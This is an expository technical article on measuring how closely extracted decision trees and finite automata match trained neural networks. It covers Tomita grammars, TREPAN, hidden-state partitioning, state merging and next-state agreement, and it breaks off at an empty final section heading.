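# Agreement-based fidelity in rule and automaton extraction from recurrent networks

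## What does it mean for an extracted model to agree with a network?

Rule extraction builds a small, readable model (a list of if-then rules, a decision tree, a finite automaton) that imitates a trained neural network. The network stores what it has learned in a large number of weights, and inspecting them reveals very little about how it treats a given input. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, dates the field to the end of the 1980s, when Gallant wrote a routine that extracted rules from a simple network to explain the inferences of an expert system. El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, reviewed 89 papers and found a burst of methods in the 1990s, then a decline, then renewed interest in recent years.

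The case for extraction has changed little in that time. *The Truth is in There* (Johansson, König and Niklasson) starts from an argument in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) that neural networks could not realise their full potential without some power of explanation. *Learning of Tree Automata applied to Neural Language Acceptors* (da Silva and Yovine, 2026) makes the case on safety grounds. It argues that explanations of single predictions do little to characterise a whole model, and proposes extracting a symbolic surrogate to reason about instead. How well this works depends on how closely the surrogate matches the network. The match is usually measured by *fidelity*, the share of test inputs on which the two give the same answer.

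### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time. As it goes it maintains a hidden state, which is a list of real numbers that serves as its only memory of what came before. Two functions do all the work:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

yₜ = g(hₜ)

Here xₜ is the symbol at position t, hₜ is the hidden state after that symbol, and yₜ is the output. On the string 011, the network starts with a fixed h₀, computes h₁ from h₀ and the symbol 0, then h₂ from h₁ and the symbol 1, then h₃ from h₂ and the last 1. The label of the whole string is g(h₃), with 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". In the simplest design, the Elman network, f multiplies the old hidden state and the new symbol by weight matrices, adds the results, and maps each number into a fixed range. Training adjusts the weights until the final labels match those in a training set. More elaborate designs use a more complicated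 f but follow the same scheme.

Since the hidden state is the network's whole memory, if two strings lead to the same hidden state, the network must respond identically to any symbols that follow. *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (2025) builds its extraction procedure on this fact. A network that only ever visited four distinct hidden states would already be a four-state machine, and one could copy it exactly. But the hidden states of trained networks usually scatter over a continuous space, so a finite copy has to treat many slightly different vectors as the same state.

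### Finite automata and the Tomita grammars

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a machine with finitely many states, one fixed move for each combination of state and symbol, and some states marked as accepting. A DFA for the rule "no three 0s in a row" can have four states, named Clear, One, Two and Dead, and start in Clear. The first three names record how many 0s in a row the machine has just read, and Dead means that the string has already broken the rule. Reading a 0 moves the machine from Clear to One, from One to Two and from Two to Dead. Reading a 1 in any of the first three states moves it to Clear. Once in Dead, it stays there. Every state except Dead is accepting.

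The string 00100 takes this machine through One, Two, Clear, One and Two. Two is an accepting state, so the machine accepts the string. The string 10001 takes it through Clear, One, Two, Dead and Dead, and the machine rejects the string.

Marzouk (2020), in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines*, uses one definition for both DFAs and recurrent networks: an alphabet, a set of states, a starting state, a transition function and an output function. A DFA has finitely many states and outputs 0 or 1, while the states of a recurrent network are vectors of real numbers. Marzouk also recalls a classical theorem that every language recognised by some DFA (a *regular* language) has a unique smallest DFA. The theorem matters for scoring because it makes it meaningful to ask whether an extracted automaton is *the* right one.

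"No three 0s in a row" is the fourth of seven small regular languages that Tomita published in 1982. *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (2022) describes them as a standard benchmark and notes that their definitions vary slightly from paper to paper. A common version follows, where an asterisk means "repeated zero or more times".

| Grammar | Strings it accepts | States in the smallest DFA |
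|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1* | 2 |
| 2 | (10)* | 3 |
| 3 | an odd run of 1s is always followed by an even run of 0s | 5 |
| 4 | no 000 anywhere | 4 |
| 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 |
| 6 | the number of 0s minus the number of 1s is a multiple of 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 0\*1\*0\*1\* | 5 |

These counts include a dead state where the language needs one. Some papers leave it out and report one state fewer for grammars 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7. Such toy languages are appealing because the experimenter knows the right answer for every string, which is almost never true for a network that does useful work.

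### Three sets of labels and three scores

Any extraction experiment of this kind involves three ways of labelling a string x. The *ground truth* G(x) is the correct label, here the one that the grammar gives. The network's label is N(x), and after imperfect training it may differ from G(x). The extracted model's label is M(x), and it may differ from both. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, define three scores on a test set of n strings. In plain notation they are:

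accuracy of M = (number of test strings with M(x) = G(x)) / n

fidelity of M to N = (number of test strings with M(x) = N(x)) / n

success rate = (number of extraction runs whose automaton has accuracy 1) / (number of runs)

Replacing M with N in the first line gives the network's accuracy. The formula for fidelity does not use G, so one can compute fidelity on strings whose correct labels are unknown. Success rate is computed without N, so it measures whether extraction recovers the grammar but not whether it copies the network. The printed formula for fidelity in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) adds up |N(x) − M(x)| over the test strings. That sum counts disagreements, so a perfect imitation would score 0. The paper reports perfect scores as 100, so its figures must be percentages of agreement.

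An invented example shows how much the scores can differ. Suppose that a network has learned grammar 4 imperfectly. It rejects a string as soon as 000 appears, but after two more 1s it treats the string as if 000 had never appeared. Three extraction runs on this network produce three automata. The automaton from run 1 has a misplaced arrow from Dead back to Clear on a 1, so it rejects only strings that end in 000. Run 2 yields the correct four-state machine for grammar 4. Run 3 yields a machine that goes to Dead after two 0s in a row.

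| String | Ground truth | Network | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1001 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 00100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 101010 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 11000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0001 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 00011 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1000111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | | 8/10 | 7/10 | 10/10 | 7/10 |
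| **Fidelity** | | | 9/10 | 8/10 | 5/10 |

The success rate is 1/3, since only run 2 has 100% accuracy. Runs 1 and 3 both have 70% accuracy, but the automaton from run 1 matches the network most closely, while the one from run 3 agrees with it no more often than chance. Run 2 recovers the grammar, so it doesn't reproduce the network's two mistakes. Zhou named this conflict between accuracy and fidelity and proposed a remedy.

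The success rate in this example also depends on ten strings. Wang and colleagues describe a success as an automaton identical to the ground-truth DFA, but their formula counts any automaton with a perfect score on the test set. An automaton that followed grammar 4 for strings of up to seven symbols and rejected all longer strings would count as a success here.

Even so, the success rate is a much stricter measure than average accuracy. Wang and colleagues ran 130 extractions per network and grammar, combining ten random starting values of the hidden state with thirteen settings of the extraction procedure. For second-order networks, the success rate was 100% on grammar 1 and 50% on grammar 3, with an average of 75% over the seven grammars. With Elman networks on grammar 2, *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018) found automata whose accuracy averaged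 close to 100%, but a success rate of only around 10%. Most of those automata made errors, but on very few of the test strings.

Fidelity is informative only when the network or the automaton makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues point out that if both score 100% on the test set, their fidelity on it is automatically 1. To get a more realistic test, they flipped the labels of four training strings, trained five types of network on the altered data for grammars 3, 4 and 7, and extracted one automaton from each. Twelve of the fifteen fidelities were 0.93 or higher. The two lowest, 0.69 on grammar 4 and 0.40 on grammar 7, came from the multiplicative integration network, a variant in which the input and the hidden state multiply each other. Since the automaton has only two possible answers, reversing all of its answers on grammar 7 would raise its fidelity from 0.40 to 0.60.

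Wang and colleagues attribute the low fidelity to the network's sensitivity to noise. That explanation seems incomplete, because the same networks still had an accuracy of 0.99. Fidelity also rose with a finer division of the hidden states, which suggests that the extraction caused much of the problem. The figures come from a single trial, so they can show that an accurate network may yield a poor extracted model, but they provide little evidence of how often this happens.

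### Four criteria of quality

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed four criteria for the quality of extracted rules, including fidelity, accuracy and consistency. Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, explains consistency as the extent to which different networks trained on the same task yield equivalent rules. Zhou's weaker version requires only that the rules from different training sessions classify the test examples the same way. The stronger version is practical for DFAs because a computer can efficiently check whether two automata accept exactly the same strings.

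The last of the four criteria, comprehensibility, is usually measured by size, meaning the number of rules and of conditions per rule, or the number of states in an automaton. Fidelity means little without it. A large branching table that stored the network's answer to every test string would have 100% fidelity on those strings but explain nothing. High fidelity is interesting when a small model achieves it, so papers that report fidelity without size leave out information readers need to interpret the score.

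Later authors have added to the list. Johansson and colleagues use five criteria from Craven and Shavlik, which omit consistency and add scalability (whether running time and readability stay acceptable as networks grow) and generality (whether the method requires a special kind of network or training). El Mekkaoui and colleagues include completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover. A DFA is always complete in this sense because it has a transition for every symbol in every state, so it will label any string, including strings unlike anything in the extraction data.

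### Querying the network or reading its hidden states

Extraction methods also differ in how much of the network they use. A *black-box* method, which the older literature calls "pedagogical", uses the network as a teacher. It submits inputs, records the yes-or-no labels the network returns, and applies an ordinary learning algorithm to build the model from them. The teacher does not have to be a neural network. Johansson and colleagues applied their method to an ensemble of decision trees without changing its principle.

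A *hidden-state* method also records the vectors hₜ that the network passes through and groups them into the states of an automaton. ("Decompositional" methods go further and write rules for each neuron.) All but one of the algorithms in Jacobsson's survey of work on recurrent networks read hidden states. One reason for this preference is that black-box extraction, as Wang and colleagues remark, becomes extremely slow for networks that process complicated data. But hidden-state methods depend on the network's architecture. An earlier method for learning nested-bracket languages, for example, looked for disagreements by searching the hidden states of a recurrent network, so it could not handle other designs. Da Silva and Yovine replaced the search with random sampling, which let the method work on transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and on anything else that returns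 a yes or a no.

Fidelity compares only final labels, so its formula is the same whether or not the extraction method uses the network's hidden states. Methods that use hidden states can also measure next-state agreement, which is how often the automaton moves to the state that matches the network's new hidden state. Label agreement alone cannot distinguish two machines that produce the same labels through quite different internal processes.

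### What "99% fidelity" leaves open

A fidelity score applies only to the strings on which it was measured, and papers do not always specify which strings those were. Slimi and colleagues report 100% fidelity on all seven Tomita grammars. On grammar 6, their network had an accuracy of 99.89%, so it mislabelled a few strings, while the extracted automaton had three states, the number the grammar requires. If that automaton is the correct one, it must disagree with the network wherever the network is wrong, and its fidelity on those same strings would be 99.89%. A three-state automaton is unlikely to reproduce a few rare mistakes, so the most likely explanation is that the two figures come from different strings. Slimi and colleagues also warn that their automata may accept words that the network rejects and, if the sample is too small, reject words that it accepts.

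The choice of strings can also hide how a network behaves on a whole class of inputs. The earlier method that da Silva and Yovine revised queried the network only on well-bracketed strings and labelled all others "reject". If a network accepted every string, the method would still return a grammar that excludes unbalanced brackets, and a fidelity test confined to well-bracketed strings would not detect the error.

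No test can cover every string. There are 1,048,576 binary strings of length 20 alone, and the number doubles with each additional symbol. A fidelity of 99% over all strings of length 20 would leave more than ten thousand on which the automaton and network disagree, without showing which strings these are or whether they have anything in common.

A fidelity of 99% means that the extracted automaton and the network gave the same label to 99% of the test strings. People who extract automata usually want to conclude more than this: that the two will also agree on new strings from the same source, that they will agree on every string, that the automaton's states correspond to something in the network, or that a property proved of the automaton is also true of the network. Each of these claims needs different evidence beyond the score.

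## How did TREPAN build and score a tree that imitates a network?

TREPAN is a black-box method that extracts a decision tree from a trained network. Each internal node of the tree tests the input, for example "is the patient over 60?", and each branch leads to another test or to a leaf, which gives the class. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), used fidelity both to decide where to grow the tree and to score the finished tree. Their networks took a fixed list of features, had at most one layer of hidden units, and were not recurrent.

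### Growing the tree

An ordinary tree learner such as C4.5 learns from examples with ground-truth labels. TREPAN first replaces those labels with the network's, then builds the tree without using the ground truth. It therefore treats the network's answers as correct even when they are wrong.

TREPAN starts with a single leaf and repeatedly replaces a leaf with a test that has two branches. Each test divides the examples between its branches, so ordinary tree learners have very few examples for choosing tests near the bottom of the tree. TREPAN avoids this problem by creating artificial inputs and using the network as an *oracle* to label them. Craven and Shavlik required at least 1,000 instances, real or artificial, before each split. Their heart-disease data had 303 patients, with about 273 in each training set, so more than 700 of the instances used to choose even the first test were artificial.

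To make an artificial instance, TREPAN draws each feature's value from its *marginal distribution*, the distribution of that feature's values in the training data regardless of the other features. It models this distribution with frequency counts for discrete features and a smoothed density estimate for continuous ones. The instance must also satisfy every test on the path from the top of the tree to the current node.

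The algorithm then looks for the single-feature test that best separates the network's classes, and tries to improve it by building an *m-of-n* test, which an instance passes when at least m of the n conditions hold. For example, 2-of-{a, not b, c} requires at least two of the three. The search adds one condition at a time, and either keeps m fixed or raises it by one. A feature can't appear in two *m-of-n* tests on the same path, because the algorithm might then have to solve a hard logic problem to generate an instance that reaches the node.

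A new node becomes a permanent leaf if it almost certainly covers a single class. If p is the proportion of instances at the node that belong to its most common class, the condition is:

prob(p < 1 − ε) < δ

Craven and Shavlik set both ε and δ to 0.05, so the algorithm requires 95% confidence that the network gives the same label to at least 95% of the instances that reach the node. Craven's doctoral thesis on the method, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), derives how many instances this takes when all those seen so far belong to one class. The formula is z²(1 − ε)/ε, where z is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and it gives 52 instances.

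Nodes that fail the leaf test wait in a queue, and TREPAN next expands the one with the highest value of:

f(n) = reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n))

Here reach(n) is the estimated share of all instances that reach node n, and fidelity(n) is the share of those on which the tree and the network agree. So f(n) is the share of all instances that end up at n with a label different from the network's. The sum of f over all the leaves is the tree's total disagreement with the network, and the algorithm expands the leaf that contributes most to it. Suppose that half of all instances reach node A, where agreement is 96%, and a tenth reach node B, where agreement is 60%. Then f(A) is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02 and f(B) is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04, so the algorithm expands B first, even though far fewer instances reach it.

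Growth stops at 15 internal nodes, the number in a complete tree with four levels of tests. Any nodes still in the queue stay as leaves, however mixed their classes are. The 95% condition therefore holds for some leaves but is not guaranteed for the whole tree.

### Fidelity on artificial inputs and on real ones

The fidelity in this formula and the fidelity in the published results are both agreement rates, but they are measured on examples from different distributions. While growing the tree, TREPAN estimates agreement on training examples mixed with artificial instances it generates. For the published results, Craven and Shavlik measured agreement on real test examples that TREPAN had not seen. Craven explains that examples held back from extraction give an unbiased estimate, and that real examples weight each kind of input by how often it occurs.

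The two distributions can differ greatly because drawing each feature separately ignores every connection between features. Suppose two yes-or-no features always match in real data and are "yes" half the time. Independent sampling would give them different values in half of the queries, creating cases that never occur in real data. The network would still label these cases, although its training did not determine how it should. TREPAN might then use some of its 15 tests to match those arbitrary labels, which would not improve its score on the test set.

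Craven tried to make the queries more realistic by re-estimating the distributions at individual nodes, using only the training examples that reach them. In the example above, once the tree has tested one of the two features, all the training examples on each branch have the matching value of the other, so new queries will have it too. But the refinement made almost no difference to fidelity on any of the six data sets in the thesis.

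Removing the artificial instances had a larger and less uniform effect. Fidelity clearly fell on three of the six data sets. It barely changed on congressional voting records or on protein-coding DNA, where the training sets were so large that queries added little. On data about faults in telephone lines, whose features have many known dependencies, it rose from 89.3% to over 95%. Craven blamed the lower figure on misleading queries. Marginal sampling still worked better than uniform sampling, which ignores even how common each value is. Switching to uniform sampling lowered fidelity considerably on three data sets, most of all on the telephone data.

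Several later methods kept the oracle but changed how they made the queries. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) describes two of them. Krishnan and colleagues generate examples with a genetic algorithm and filter out the outliers, while Faifer and colleagues add further heuristics for generating examples.

### Results on four data sets

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four problems: diagnosing heart disease (303 examples); recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins (468); recognising protein-coding regions of DNA (20,000); and predicting US Congress members' parties from their votes (435). They left out the vote on freezing physicians' fees to make the last problem harder.

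They used 10-fold cross-validation for three of the problems. They divided the data into ten parts and, for each part, trained a network on the other nine, extracted a tree from it and tested both on the part left out. They used four parts for protein coding. For comparison, they trained C4.5 and ID2-of-3, a similar learner that uses m-of-n tests, on the ground-truth labels. All figures below are percentages of test examples.

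| Data set | TREPAN fidelity | TREPAN accuracy | Network accuracy | ID2-of-3 accuracy | C4.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voting | 95.9 | 90.8 | 92.2 | 87.8 | 89.2 |
| Heart disease | 94.1 | 81.8 | 84.5 | 74.6 | 71.0 |
| Protein coding | 92.4 | 91.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 | 90.3 |
| Promoters | 85.7 | 87.6 | 90.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |

Craven and Shavlik concluded that the trees closely approximated their networks and were as comprehensible as ordinary decision trees. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than those of the other two learners on every data set, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. Although TREPAN never used the ground-truth labels directly, learning from the network's labels, with as many extra examples as it needed, produced better trees than learning from the correct labels.

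The evidence on comprehensibility is weaker. TREPAN's protein-coding trees averaged 10 internal nodes, against 155 for C4.5, but a node with an m-of-n test can hold many conditions. When every condition is counted, the protein-coding averages are 36 for TREPAN and 155 for C4.5, and TREPAN's promoter trees are about twice the size of C4.5's (23.8 against 11.2). Craven and Shavlik measured only the size of the trees and did not test whether people could understand them.

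Fidelity was also lowest on promoters, where the trees agreed with the ground truth slightly more often than with the networks they were supposed to copy. Craven suggests that the promoter networks gave significant weight to many of the 57 features, a dependence that a tree cannot represent concisely.

The fidelity figures are averages over several trees, each extracted from a different network, so they describe the method rather than any particular tree. On heart disease, 94.1% fidelity means about 18 disagreements over 303 patients, spread across ten trees. The paper gives no fidelity for the C4.5 and ID2-of-3 trees, which is a more serious gap. Two models that are usually right will usually agree, even if neither has copied the other, so without that comparison it is hard to tell how much of the agreement came from imitation. Craven says he chose these problems because networks did better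 on them than ordinary trees, so the accuracy results may not carry over to other problems.

### Ensembles, elevators and exchange rates

For the thesis, Craven raised the minimum number of instances to 10,000 and the size limit to 31 internal nodes. Each run produced a sequence of trees, and he chose the one with the highest fidelity on a tenth of the training data that he had held back. Fidelity on the six data sets ranged from 89.1% on promoters to 96.8% on voting. For the telephone data, TREPAN imitated an ensemble of twenty networks.

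Craven also tested TREPAN on two networks that other researchers had built without extraction in mind. One controlled a car in a simulated building with four elevators, choosing at each point whether the car should stop or continue. A tree with four internal nodes agreed with the network on 89.4% of decisions under the traffic pattern used for training and extraction, in which all passengers were going down. Under two other patterns, which included passengers going up, Craven measured fidelity of 90.8% and 91.9%. Agreement therefore held up when the test distribution changed, though all three patterns came from the same simulated building.

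The other network predicted the daily exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. Its inputs were 69 features, including indicators computed from past rates, so the network received the history of the series as a fixed list of numbers. TREPAN could not have handled a sequence of arbitrary length. Craven extracted a tree with five internal nodes that predicted only whether the rate would rise or fall. On 216 test days, the network was right 61.6% of the time and the tree 60.6%, a difference of about two days. *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, a later article on the same experiment, makes the slightly stronger claim that the tree equalled the network in accuracy.

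The fidelity of this tree was only about 80%. Fidelity reached that level with the tree's first test and hardly improved as the tree grew. Although the tree and the network had similar accuracy, they must therefore have disagreed on roughly 43 of the 216 days, with each right on about half of those.

Craven nevertheless argued that the tree had captured the main structure of the network. Many of the network's predictions were close to zero, where a tiny change turns "up" into "down", and a small tree could not follow all of these fluctuations. He showed that trading on the tree's predictions would have produced a profit curve very close to the network's. This is indirect evidence, because profits depend on what the market did as well as on the strength of the predictions. The elevator experiment provides better evidence. Craven plotted the values that the network assigned to stopping and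 continuing, and nearly all the disagreements between the tree and the network fell where the two values were about equal. Fidelity gives these disagreements the same weight as ones where the network strongly preferred one action.

### TREPAN as a baseline

Researchers still often use TREPAN for comparison. Kopanja, Savić and Longo (2025), in *CORTEX*, included it among the baselines for a new tree extractor. They also cite a 2007 study by Martens and colleagues, who extracted trees from support vector machines, another kind of opaque classifier. In that study, TREPAN had the best average performance and consistently beat C4.5 used as an extractor, but it required more computation.

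Some comparisons use the name TREPAN for a much simpler procedure. In *NN2Rules*, Lal and Mithal (2022) trained a tree on the network's labels for its training data, without generating any queries. Their results are of little use for judging the original algorithm, but they include the fidelity of a decision tree trained independently of the network, which the 1996 paper lacks. The figures are percentages.

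| Data set | Fidelity of the independent tree | Fidelity of simplified TREPAN |
|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 94.1 | 94.9 |
| Contraception | 82.0 | 93.6 |
| Nursery admissions | 98.4 | 98.4 |
| Car acceptability | 93.1 | 95.1 |

On the nursery data, a tree trained without the network's labels agreed with the network just as often as one trained to copy them, so the fidelity of 98.4% is not evidence of successful imitation. On the contraception data, where the network was right only 64.7% of the time, training on its labels raised fidelity by more than eleven points. On the car data, overall fidelity was 95.1%, but it was only 38.5% on the test cases that the network got wrong.

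*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) classes TREPAN as an empirical surrogate, which approximates a model, whereas other surrogates must match the model on every input. Lal and Mithal built a surrogate of the exact kind by deriving rules from the network's weights. Its fidelity is 100% by construction, but it needed 12,802 rules on the income data. Keeping only the 553 rules that applied to at least one training example lowered fidelity to 99.2%. The simplified TREPAN tree reached 94.9%, but its 15 tests are much less to read than 553 rules.

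## How is an automaton read off hidden states, and does it move to the same next state?

Unlike TREPAN's trees, an automaton can read strings of any length. Most methods for extracting one divide the network's hidden-state space into finitely many regions (a *partition*), treat each region as a state, and record which region the network enters after each symbol. The partition allows a closer comparison than final labels do, because one can check after every symbol whether the automaton's state matches the region the network has entered.

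### Cutting the hidden-state space into boxes

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, used a simple partition that cuts each hidden unit's output range, from 0 to 1, into q equal intervals. This gives a network with N hidden units qᴺ box-shaped regions. The network accepts a string if a designated hidden unit ends above 0.5.

The number of boxes grows quickly, but the algorithm only explores those that the network reaches:

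1. Take the network's initial hidden vector and call its region state 1.
2. From that vector, feed the network each symbol of the alphabet separately and note the region in which it lands.
3. If the region is new, create a state for it and keep the vector as its representative. If the region already has a state, draw the arrow and discard the vector.
4. Do the same from the representative of each new state, in order of creation, until every state has an arrow for every symbol.
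5. Minimize the result, which means merging any states that no further input could tell apart.

A single vector represents each region, so every state gets exactly one transition per symbol and the result is always a DFA. But the algorithm never checks whether other vectors in the same region would move to a different region. A region can also contain both accepting and rejecting vectors, because with q = 3 the middle interval runs from 1/3 to 2/3. As Jacobsson points out, the algorithm gives the whole region the label of the first vector to arrive.

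Omlin and Giles illustrate the procedure with two hidden units and q = 3, so the hidden-state space is a square cut into nine boxes. The language is "no three 0s in a row". The network starts in region 1, which is accepting. A 1 keeps it there and a 0 takes it to region 2. (The paper's text swaps these two symbols, but the automaton would then accept 000.) From region 2, a 0 leads to region 3 and a 1 to region 4. The algorithm next expands regions 3 and 4, then 5 and 6, and stops without entering the other three boxes. The table below gives one complete automaton that fits this description.

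| State | Accepting? | After a 0 | After a 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | yes | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | yes | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | yes | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | no | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | no | 5 | 6 |

States 1 and 4 accept the same continuations, so minimization merges them. It also merges states 5 and 6, which reject everything. The four remaining states are the Clear, One, Two and Dead states of the smallest DFA for this grammar.

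Different values of q can yield different automata from the same network, and Omlin and Giles often found several that labelled the whole training set correctly. They recommended starting at q = 2 and stopping at the first such automaton, which was always also the smallest in their experiments. The training labels are the ground truth, so this rule selects an automaton for its accuracy, not its fidelity to the network.

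### Clusters and conflicting moves

Equal boxes are drawn without regard to where the hidden vectors lie, so a boundary can split a tight group of them. They also become impractical in larger networks, since with 100 hidden units even q = 2 gives about 10³⁰ boxes. Many later methods therefore use *k-means*, which places k centres among the recorded vectors, assigns each vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This produces k regions, however many hidden units the network has.

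Jacobsson's survey lists eight ways to partition the hidden states and notes that no study had compared them. *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026) still uses clustering to build transducers, which are automata that output a string instead of a label.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) recorded the hidden vectors of networks reading test strings, clustered them with k-means, and counted the moves between clusters. These moves often conflict, because two vectors in the same cluster can go to different clusters on the same symbol. Wang and colleagues kept the most frequent move, which according to Marzouk is the usual solution. If 90 of 100 recorded moves from cluster A on a 0 lead to cluster B and the other ten lead to C, the automaton will always move from A to B on a 0. Omlin and Giles's algorithm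 would not detect the conflict, since it follows only one vector out of A.

Jacobsson's own algorithm handles conflicts differently. It keeps the frequencies as probabilities and refines the partition step by step, which may or may not lead to a deterministic machine. Recorded moves can also have gaps, because some symbol may never occur in some region. Jacobsson describes a method by Schellhammer and colleagues that fills these gaps with moves to a "rescue state", so the automaton can continue reading.

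### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis, in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, worked in the opposite direction, starting with far too many states and merging them. They first built a *prefix tree*, which has one state for each distinct prefix of the sampled strings. For the strings 00 and 01, the tree has four states, one each for the empty string, 0, 00 and 01. Each state stores the network's label for that prefix and the hidden vector the network had reached. The tree has no loops, so it cannot accept any string that does not occur in the sample.

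The algorithm merges two states if they have the same label and the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds 1 − κ. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. A merged state keeps the arrows of both originals, which creates the loops that let the automaton process new strings. Merging can also leave a state with two arrows for the same symbol, but any such machine has an equivalent DFA. The last step is to minimize the automaton.

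The extracted automaton depends heavily on κ. On grammar 2, which accepts repetitions of the string 10, κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. With κ = 0.4 the automaton was almost minimal. With κ = 0.01 it was correct but highly redundant, and minimization reduced it to the right size.

A small κ works because the units in these networks tend to *saturate*, meaning that their values approach −1 or 1. Two fully saturated vectors of 100 units that differ in a single unit have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 keeps them apart. Merrill and Tsilivis proved a version of this for imperfect saturation. If d is the number of units and each vector, scaled to length 1, lies within ε of its saturated version, then two vectors that pass the threshold share the same saturated state whenever:

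√κ < √2 (1/√d − ε)

With d = 100 and κ = 0.01, this holds for ε below about 0.03.

Merrill and Tsilivis built trees from 300 strings of length 10 and tested the automata on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols, with five runs per grammar. The automata were always correct on grammars 1 to 6. On grammar 7 they averaged 99.62% accuracy and were fully correct in three of the five runs. A k-means extraction with k = 20 also succeeded on grammars 1 to 6, but on grammar 7 it produced a one-state machine with 57.35% accuracy. The networks had reached 100% accuracy, so these figures measure agreement with the network as well as with the grammar.

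They also compared two snapshots of a network trained on grammar 6, taken after 2 and 20 passes through the training data. Both had perfect accuracy on the development set, but the later snapshot yielded the correct automaton from far fewer strings. On most grammars, the number of states before minimization also tended to fall as training continued. Two networks can therefore give the same labels even when one's hidden states resemble those of a finite automaton more closely than the other's.

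### Next-state agreement

To measure this resemblance, write R(h) for the region that contains the hidden vector h, and δ(s, x) for the state to which the automaton moves from state s on symbol x. At each step, one checks whether:

δ(R(hₜ), xₜ₊₁) = R(hₜ₊₁)

The left side is the region the automaton moves to from the network's current region, and the right side is the region the network enters. *Next-state agreement* is the share of steps at which the two are equal.

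When an automaton always follows the most frequent move, its next-state agreement on the recorded strings is simply the share of recorded moves that this rule kept. If n(r, x, s) is the number of moves from region r to region s on symbol x, then:

next-state agreement = Σ maxₛ n(r, x, s) / Σ n(r, x, s)

The numerator sums over all pairs of region and symbol, and the denominator sums over all recorded moves. For region A and symbol 0, the result is 90/100. Anyone who extracts an automaton by counting moves already has the numbers for this calculation.

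New strings are a harder test because they can take the network into regions that have no state in the automaton. Omlin and Giles mention that large test sets, especially ones with many long strings, reach many more regions than the extraction does. Steps into regions without a state should count as disagreements, because leaving them out would restrict the score to the part of the network's behaviour that the automaton can describe.

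Minimization also affects the score, because merging regions can raise next-state agreement but never lower it. In the nine-box example, moving to region 4 when the network goes to region 1 is an error before minimization but not afterwards, since the two regions have become one state. If all hidden vectors belong to a single region, every move leads back to that region, so next-state agreement is 100% for any network, even though the automaton gives every string the same label.

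If the partition is so fine that every recorded vector has its own region, no two recorded moves can conflict. Agreement on the recorded strings is again 100%, but only because the automaton has memorized them. A next-state score therefore means little without the number of regions, the fidelity of the labels and a test on new strings.

Even a sensible partition can get a high score from easy steps. In random strings of 0s and 1s, the first 000 is complete after 14 symbols on average, so in a string of 100 symbols the DFA for grammar 4 spends about 86 steps going from Dead to Dead. If the network also has a stable region for strings containing 000, an automaton could score about 86% without making a single correct move before 000 appears. Scoring each state separately would show where the automaton fails.

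### Restarting at each step or running freely

The formula for next-state agreement puts the automaton back into the network's region before every step, so an error at one step has no effect on the next. In a *free-running* comparison, the automaton starts in the network's initial region and afterwards relies on its own state:

s₀ = R(h₀), sₜ₊₁ = δ(sₜ, xₜ₊₁)

One then compares sₜ with R(hₜ) at each step. Label fidelity is also a free-running score, because the automaton reads the whole string without correction and is compared with the network only at the end.

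A free-running automaton follows the network until its first wrong move. If the one-step score is 99% and errors are independent, the probability of 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If no later move corrects an error, the automaton ends the other 63% of runs in the wrong state.

Whether errors get repaired depends on the automaton. In the DFA for grammar 4, the next 1 corrects a miscounted 0, provided that neither machine has reached Dead. But a two-state automaton that tracks whether the number of 1s is even stays wrong after one wrong move until a second wrong move cancels the first. With independent errors at 1% of steps, its state after 100 steps would be correct in (1 + 0.98¹⁰⁰)/2 of runs, or 57%, only slightly better than guessing.

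Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the automaton and the network are both deterministic and will disagree in the same way whenever the same situation recurs. A one-step score of 99% on strings of 100 symbols means an average of one wrong step per string. If every string contains exactly one wrong step, the automaton follows none of them all the way through, but if all the wrong steps fall in 1% of the strings, it follows the other 99% perfectly. The one-step score is the same in both cases, while a free-running test would give different results.

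### Published next-state scores

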